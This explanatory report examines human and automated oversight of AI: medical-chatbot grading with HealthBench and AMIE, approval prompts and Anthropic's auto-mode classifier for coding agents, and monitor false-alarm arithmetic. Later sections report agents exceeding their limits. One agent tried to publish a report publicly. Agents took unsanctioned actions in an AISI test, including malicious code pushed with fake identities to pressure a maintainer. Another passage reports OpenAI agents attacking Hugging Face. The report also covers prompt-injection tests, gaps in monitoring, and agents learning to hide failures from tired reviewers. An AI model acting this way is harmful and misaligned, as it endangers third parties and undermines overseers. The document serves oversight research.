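To help reviewers catch rare errors, employers can change the examples they practise on. Epping and Caplin ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Blasts, a type of immature blood cell, appeared in 20% of the images to be labelled. Annotators missed fewer blasts when the practice images with known answers contained a balanced mix of positive and negative cases. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and statistically correcting the probabilities made the labels more accurate. A company could do the same in AI review by adding more known errors to the queue than occur naturally. It would have to watch for extra false alarms, which do more harm as the AI improves.

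Another approach is to stop asking people to check everything. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The formula gives a reason to expect this. If the AI is 98% accurate on 900 of 1,000 cases and 60% accurate on the other 100, the reviewers in the earlier table would add about 165 errors to the first group and remove 14 from the second. They should review only a random sample of the first group, to check that the AI is still as accurate as expected.

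## Physicians judging medical chatbots: rubrics and simulated consultations

The reviewers in the last section checked every answer themselves, so their work grew with the number of answers. Companies that build medical chatbots have tried to use physicians' time more efficiently. OpenAI had physicians write what a good answer to each test question should contain, and a language model now applies those standards to any number of answers. Google had an AI question the patient and a physician review the finished case later.

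### How HealthBench turns opinions into points

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test for medical chatbots, in May 2025. The company worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries on the test's 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. HLTH (2025) reports that some conversations are synthetic and others come from people who were trying to make models fail. Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or clinician, and the model being tested writes the next reply.

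Every conversation has its own *rubric*, a list of criteria written by physicians, each worth between −10 and +10 points. There are 48,562 criteria in all, or nearly ten per conversation. A grading model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion, with no partial credit. *TheraAgent* (2026), which uses part of the benchmark, gives the formula:

score = points earned / maximum possible points

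The maximum counts only the positive criteria, because an ideal reply would meet none of the negative ones.

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. The chatbot replies that a doctor must see the baby today, and that a cold bath will help in the meantime.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a doctor must see the baby urgently | +10 | Yes | 10 |
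| Asks about feeding or unusual sleepiness | +5 | No | 0 |
| Recommends a cold bath | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The reply earns 4 of 15 points, or 27%. If the grader overlooked the bath, the score would be 67%. Random errors like this mostly cancel out over 5,000 conversations, but a grader that regularly missed bad advice would inflate every model's score.

At 30 seconds per criterion, a physician would need about 405 hours to grade one model's replies once. A developer can instead run the grading model on every new version.

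### The grader compared with physicians

To check the grader, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether replies met certain criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements from 186 physicians. They report that the GPT-4.1 grader had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between the grader and physicians and among physicians, so the grader matched a physician about as well as another physician would.

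That is a modest standard, because physicians judging the same reply on the same criterion, usually in pairs, disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged criteria met 77% of the time, so their kappa is roughly 0.36, somewhat lower than that of the crowdworkers who labelled the TikTok comments.

When two physicians disagree, a grader can match only one of them, so even an ideal grader would match about 89% of individual verdicts. Beyond some point, a higher agreement rate may only mean that the grader has learned one group's preferences.

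Removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce the variation in verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of that variation and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance, which the data can't separate because no physician judged the same case twice.

Clearer test questions might help a little. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information that someone could have supplied. They disagreed on only 13% of cases where medical knowledge itself was uncertain, the same rate as in cases with no uncertainty. But this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

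The check covered 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, so it provides little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation. Those may be easier to apply, because most of the 34 require a value judgement, while a specific criterion, such as whether a reply recommends a cold bath, is fairly obvious to grade.

### What happens when the physician has left

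A rubric covers only what its writers anticipated. If the chatbot also told the parent to give the baby plenty of water, which can be dangerous at six weeks, the score would still be 27%, because no criterion mentions water. A physician reading the reply would probably object at once. Useful advice also earns no points if no criterion covers it.

OpenAI addresses gaps in its rubrics by having physicians continue to review responses. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes new rubrics. This should gradually fill the gaps, though each new model can make mistakes that earlier ones didn't.

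Another difficulty is that OpenAI uses the rubrics to see where its models need work. Even if a company never trains on the test questions, it will tend to keep the versions that score well, and some will score well for reasons that don't help patients. For example, a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. The user trial of the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness.

One safeguard is to have people judge the answers again without the rubric grader. OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing the first group's answers with those from several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to ChatGPT's free users, above the physicians and older models. It also found that this model less often missed warning signs or failed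 to ask for context.

The panel's comparison is better evidence than a rubric score alone, because the panel could object to things no rubric writer had foreseen. But it still comes from the company that makes the model, and it compares written answers, although most physicians don't work by writing answers.

### Harder tests and late-2026 scores

Models improved quickly on HealthBench. In 2025 OpenAI published these scores for three of its own models:

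| | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 32.0% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| Hard conversations | 0.0% | 31.6% | 46.2% |
| Criteria that at least two physicians validated | 88.7% | 92.8% | 95.7% |

The last row leaves little room for improvement. By November 2026, the full benchmark was no longer useful for comparing models either. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent project that selects and reruns medical tests, tried HealthBench on eight models and dropped it because the scores no longer separated them well.

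It kept HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI had launched in April 2026. The newer test has 525 cases drawn from clinicians' consultations, writing and documentation, and research, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Its scoring adjusts for reply length. In the spring, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and OpenAI's specialised ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59, according to Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional* (2026).

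*InclusionMed* ran each case eight times per model. The table shows three of the top ten models in its overall ranking and the median for all ten.

| Type of expertise | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Median of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| Medical understanding | 63.7 | 62.7 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Clinical decision-making | 63.6 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
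| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 47.0 |

All ten models did best at communicating with patients, so users who judge a chatbot by how well it explains things may overestimate the quality of its decisions. The averages also hide large differences. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth overall but scored only 21.0 on safety and ethics.

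OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the other nine models in all six named specialties on OpenAI's test, but came fourth in the overall ranking, which combines five tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* listed OpenAI's creation of HealthBench among the caveats to an earlier comparison. GPT-6 Astra may have had an advantage on its own developer's test, but its lower overall rank has another explanation, since it did worse than the leaders on the three tests that require a model to carry out tasks.

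In one of these, PhysicianBench, models work in a simulated health record system. The ten leading models failed 912 of 6,700 checkpoints, or about 14%. But a model must pass every checkpoint in a case to succeed, and cases average almost seven checkpoints each. A rubric with partial credit can make an answer look better than it would be in practice, because one wrong order may matter more than six correct ones.

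### An AI that may not give advice

HealthBench tests a single reply. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an experimental chatbot that conducts a whole consultation by text. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version that leaves the medical decision to a physician:

1. An actor playing a patient chats with the AI, which asks about symptoms and history. It may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment for that person, and a second program checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it.
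2. The AI writes a structured note with its proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A physician later reads the note beside the full transcript and can edit any part of it. The physician then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The physician is in the loop because the physician must approve every diagnosis before it reaches the patient. This review happens after the chat, so nobody has to watch the chat live.

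For comparison, two groups of clinicians also took histories, and like the AI, they were not allowed to give advice. One group consisted of 20 primary care physicians with a median of 4.5 years' experience, and the other of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with the AI and once with each group. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and 19 others judged the results.

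| | AI | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Important warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

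A language model judged the diagnoses in the third row against the known answers. The actors also preferred the AI's manner.

The study shows that an AI can do well in a procedure designed around an AI, but not that AMIE is a better clinician than the people in the study. No group consulted in its usual way. Physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses as they go, but here they had to avoid doing so, with no training in the new procedure. Vedadi and colleagues, who all worked for Google's parent company, say that the study probably underestimates clinicians.

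### What the reviewing physicians added

The physicians' edits seldom improved the AI's diagnoses. Independent judges rated the list of possible diagnoses better after review in 4 of 60 cases and worse in 13. When the same reviewers edited notes written by people, they improved 12 of the 60 cases written up by physicians and 10 of the other group's.

The formula in the last section predicts this pattern. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest regression towards the mean as an explanation, in which unusually good drafts tend to get worse and poor ones better after any change. The judges thought the reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of the AI's cases.

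The reviewers' edits may have been better than the judges' ratings suggest. The reviewers consistently corrected details that the AI had made up, and often added urgent tests or referrals, which a rating of the diagnoses would not reflect. They may also have edited for purposes the judges didn't have in mind, such as billing. HealthBench found that physicians disagree about what a good answer is, so some of the "worse" edits may only have differed from what the judges would have written.

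The reviewers had the experience to judge the cases and could see the whole conversation, but they told interviewers that they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient or escalate care. For example, if the AI had failed to ask about chest pain, a reviewer couldn't ask the patient one quick question and then approve the plan.

Reviewing a case took about 60% as long as a physician's full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. This figure is approximate because it compares different studies. If a consultation took 20 minutes, reviewing 10,000 cases would take 2,000 hours, compared with about 3,300 hours for full consultations, but review time would still increase with the number of patients. The AI's notes took slightly longer to review than notes written by people because they were wordier, and reviewers found the task demanding.

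### From actors to patients

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston then tried AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report on 100 people who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version was allowed to tentatively suggest diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the visit. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it, so the supervisor was on the loop. The physician who later saw the patient received the transcript and a summary.

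Some results from the simulation carried over better than others.

| | With actors | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the AI's list | 91.7% | 90% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 56% |
| AI's plans compared with clinicians' | Better | Similar in safety and appropriateness, but less practical and less cost-effective |

AMIE included the right diagnosis in its list about as often as it had with actors, but ranked it first much less often. The studies used different versions of the AI and different ways of judging diagnoses, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of real patients. AMIE's weakness in practicality is easier to explain, because a physician who works in the clinic knows which tests the clinic can arrange and what they cost. A simulated case without a real health system gives physicians little chance to show that knowledge.

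Even the 90% may be somewhat too high. For 52 of the 98 patients analysed, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which rested on a clinician's judgement. The treating physician may have read AMIE's list before making that judgement, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients. The comparison of plans has the same problem, because AMIE's transcript may have influenced the physicians' plans.

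The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. No stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean many stopped chats in a busy health service. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints, and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care. Because a physician sat through every chat, the arrangement saved no supervision time.

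In the clinic, some physicians also had no chance to look at the AI's transcript or summary before the appointment, a problem the simulation couldn't reveal because reading the AI's notes was the reviewers' job. Physicians reported this in 16 of 60 survey responses. They returned no survey for the other 38 patients, so the true share could be higher. A plan that relies on a physician's review therefore has to provide time for it.

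The evidence from real use is more indirect for rubric scores. OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT's health responses that automated monitors flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months in 2026. That is consistent with the improvement on its tests, but OpenAI didn't report the rate, and monitoring only the text doesn't show whether anyone followed the advice or got better. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that patients can't always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate advice.

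HealthBench's conversations are also written in advance, so the facts in them don't depend on how well the model questions the patient. Real patients may leave out important information. In two of the Boston chats, the patient turned out to want help with something other than the recorded reason for the appointment. One of these concerns was about pregnancy and the other was about mental health.

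## Approving the actions of AI agents

The physicians who reviewed AMIE's cases approved one message per patient, but a programmer using an AI coding agent can face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. The agent edits a software project's files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Some commands, such as deleting a database, may be irreversible.

### From command to permission

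Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, originally asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. The procedure works like this:

1. The agent proposes a command, such as one that runs the project's tests.
2. The software checks the command against the user's permission rules, which can let it through unasked.
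3. If no rule covers the command, it appears on the screen and the agent waits.
4. The user allows it, refuses it, or allows it and clicks "don't ask again".

The user must approve each command that no rule covers. A rule approves commands the user hasn't seen, so a broad rule is riskier than a narrow one. A rule for the test command allows little else, but a rule for any Python program allows almost anything, because such a program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

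Many users have written broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing shell commands. According to the company, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, like the Python one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

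People also approve less by hand as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interpreted the increase as a "steady accumulation of trust", but added that some users may simply have been changing a default setting to suit themselves. People who distrust the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions.

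Users approve 97% of the prompts that appear. A careful user would approve just as many if nearly all the commands were harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, which is seldom a reason to reject a single command.

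### A classifier instead of a prompt

In August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. In auto mode it also ignores very broad rules like the Python one, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

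In one case Anthropic describes from its own offices, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The company then ran the classifier on the same commands. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

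| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have caught 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. If the testers and the classifier made their mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught only six, probably because some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

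Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Part of the drop could instead reflect which testers reach 50 prompts, because people who click quickly may get through more of them.

The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so programmers at work might do better. The announcement also omits the classifier's false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic benefits when customers leave agents running for hours. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to reverse it for obviously dangerous commands.

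Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the systems flagged in each mode. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode, the harmful sessions would number 63 and 72, so auto mode would look slightly worse.

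Outside firms have run tests with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without auto mode, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result.

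### A million actions

Approving agents' actions by hand becomes impractical with far fewer agents than a large company might run. At 30 seconds each, checking one million actions takes about 8,300 hours, or roughly 1,040 eight-hour shifts. If the agents take that many actions every day, the organisation needs over a thousand people who do nothing else.

An automated monitor can reduce the queue, but harmful actions are so rare that false alarms fill most of what remains. Suppose 10 of the million actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It sends people about 10,000 flags, of which nine or ten are real. In general,

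share of flags that are real = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, s is the monitor's sensitivity and f is its false alarm rate. Here the share is about one in 1,050. Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last 5% of harmful actions. The table assumes that a person spends five minutes on each flag.

| False alarm rate | Flags per million actions | Real ones | Hours of review |
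|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,009 | 9.5 | 834 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 9.5 | 84 |
| 0.01% | 109 | 9.5 | 9 |

If a person makes the final decision, that person's accuracy still limits the result. Reviewers who recognised only 13.6% of the real cases, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop about one of the ten harmful actions, even if the 95% monitor screened the actions first. Reviewers who know that a monitor has flagged an action may look harder, but after 1,000 false alarms they may also expect the next flag to be false.

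Alternatively, the monitor could block actions by itself. It would then stop nine or ten harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A coding agent can often try another route after a wrong block, so the mistake causes only a short delay. Wrongly refusing a loan or deleting a comment does more harm, so automatic blocking is easier to justify for coding agents.

Random checks, which worked well for correcting the totals in the TikTok study, are a poor way to find rare events. Even if the monitor missed all 10 harmful actions, a random sample of 10,000 actions would have only about a 10% chance of including one. An organisation has to test its monitor on planted attacks instead, which cover only the kinds of failure someone has thought of.

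### How approving can weaken the approver

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can sustain even reduced oversight without help. They argue that Bainbridge's warning about fading skills applies to people who approve an agent's work all day, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". The agent's user also has a conflict of interest, because they must examine each step but want the task finished.

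Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they have no experiment showing that it happens in agents. A tired user accepts a poor plan that an alert user would refuse, as long as it reads well. If the developer counts both users' approvals as successes in training, the agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next review weaker still. The agent might also learn which failures its users are unlikely to notice. A similar mechanism was behind the GPT-4o update, where users' approval also became a training signal.

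They sort their remedies into six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and the user reviews all the changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors and counts how many the user catches |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the task without AI |
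| Workload and scheduling | Users take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The person who approves the output doesn't benefit from its approval |

Monitoring could also track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, a sign that attention is fading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff. They also note that users may dislike safeguards that slow them down. Recording a decision first did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds, so that remedy needs testing with agents before anyone relies on it.

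Breaks, rotations, planted errors and later audits have the advantage of not depending on how alert the reviewer is when approving an action. Planted errors seem the most useful of these, because an employer can count how many each reviewer misses and stop treating a poor reviewer's approval as a safeguard.

Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise actions and follow a plan as it unfolds. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that these help but still need an attentive reader. The third is that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reject this because it assumes advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

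The evidence supports part of their argument. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, which fits the explanation that reviewers become fatigued. Lasting loss of skill is less certain. They cite reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but that task is quite different from supervising an agent, and the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results.

Fatigue also can't be the main reason that command-by-command approval failed in Anthropic's study. Fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so perfectly scheduled breaks would at best have restored a detection rate of about 17%. Changing what people approve is likely to help more than giving them rest.

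### Fewer approvals, better placed

Anthropic's researchers oppose rules that require people to approve every action an AI agent takes, according to Blockchain News. They argue that such rules would add friction without improving safety, and that experienced users develop more efficient ways to monitor agents. On this view, automated checks should handle routine actions, and people should decide the few that matter most. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes an agent makes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service.

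Mitchell and colleagues would accept much of this. Their decision design also treats attention as scarce, limits what the agent may do alone, and assigns routine checks to machines. They differ mainly on what people need to do to handle the remaining approvals. In auto mode, manual prompts return after repeated blocks, when the agent is already struggling. The user then has to judge a difficult situation after hours without approving anything, like Bainbridge's operator who arrives in an emergency without a feel for the plant. Regular practice would be worthwhile for people whose job is to make these judgments.

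Having people approve plans instead of individual actions is one way to choose better points for human decisions. Answering 200 approval prompts a day at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes. Reviewing five plans at ten minutes each takes half as long and allows 20 times as much time for each decision. But the agent may depart from its plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines the shortcuts developers use to cope with oversight, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Automatically comparing each action with the approved plan would make this shortcut safer.

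Harm can also come from a sequence of steps that each look acceptable. For example, an agent might copy customer records into a temporary folder and, an hour later, share that folder with an outside contractor. A user could reasonably approve both requests. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model in 2026 after incidents of this general kind, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. Asking for approval more often would not have solved that problem, because nobody was assessing the combined effect of the steps.

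### The maintainer who refused

A person did stop an agent in July 2026, in the incident behind the simulations described in the section on audits. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

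In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project. Outsiders can propose changes to such a project, but a *maintainer* has to approve them. The agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer recognised the danger and refused.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, helped the maintainer by warning that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Two accounts disputed the warning, and Demir began to doubt it because he didn't know that an agent controlled both. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

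This case met all four conditions for oversight: the code was open to inspection, the decision could wait, somebody had the skill and equipment to test the code, and nothing would enter the project without the maintainer's approval. The maintainer was also judging a single proposal from a stranger, so there was no long record of good suggestions to encourage automation bias. A programmer answering an agent's fiftieth approval prompt of the afternoon has almost none of these advantages.

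The second account had claimed to have reviewed the code separately, but like annotators who share a bias, it added no independent evidence. The independent evidence came from running the code.

However, it is unclear from one refusal how often other maintainers would have noticed, and neither this maintainer nor Demir was responsible for supervising the agent. The people who were responsible had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through "human vigilance" rather than a technical barrier. It is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

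### The people behind OpenAI's monitors

People do a much smaller share of the work in OpenAI's internal monitoring. In early 2026 the company used its model GPT-5.4 to review the records of coding agents used by its own staff. Over five months the model reviewed tens of millions of records and escalated about 1,000 conversations to people, none of them at the highest level of severity, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. That is about seven conversations a day, which one person could read even at half an hour each.

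A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would have produced at least 100,000 flags from the same material, so OpenAI's system must have been far more selective. Reviewers therefore had time to judge the flagged conversations, but SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that they see only conversations that look problematic. This protects employees' privacy and saves reviewers' time, but a person may never see a case that the monitor wrongly clears.

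OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, followed by increasingly thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI expanded the system in August after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

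This rule favours stopping the agent when in doubt, whereas a tired user at a permission prompt tends to let it go ahead. But the responders are on the loop, since the agent keeps working until they act. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern, and the decision can take another 30 minutes, so an agent could keep working for up to an hour. During that time, barriers that limit what the agent can reach have to protect against harm.

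OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by October the system had four automated layers before any human response. Extra layers reduce false alarms, but each can discard a real case. If four layers each passed on 95% of the real cases they received, people would see about 81% of all real cases.

The automated checks are expensive too. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers found gaps in the system as it stood in July. The testers did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was then making. Human responders can't find such gaps, however well they handle alerts, because the monitors raise no alert for what they miss, so somebody has to keep testing the monitors.
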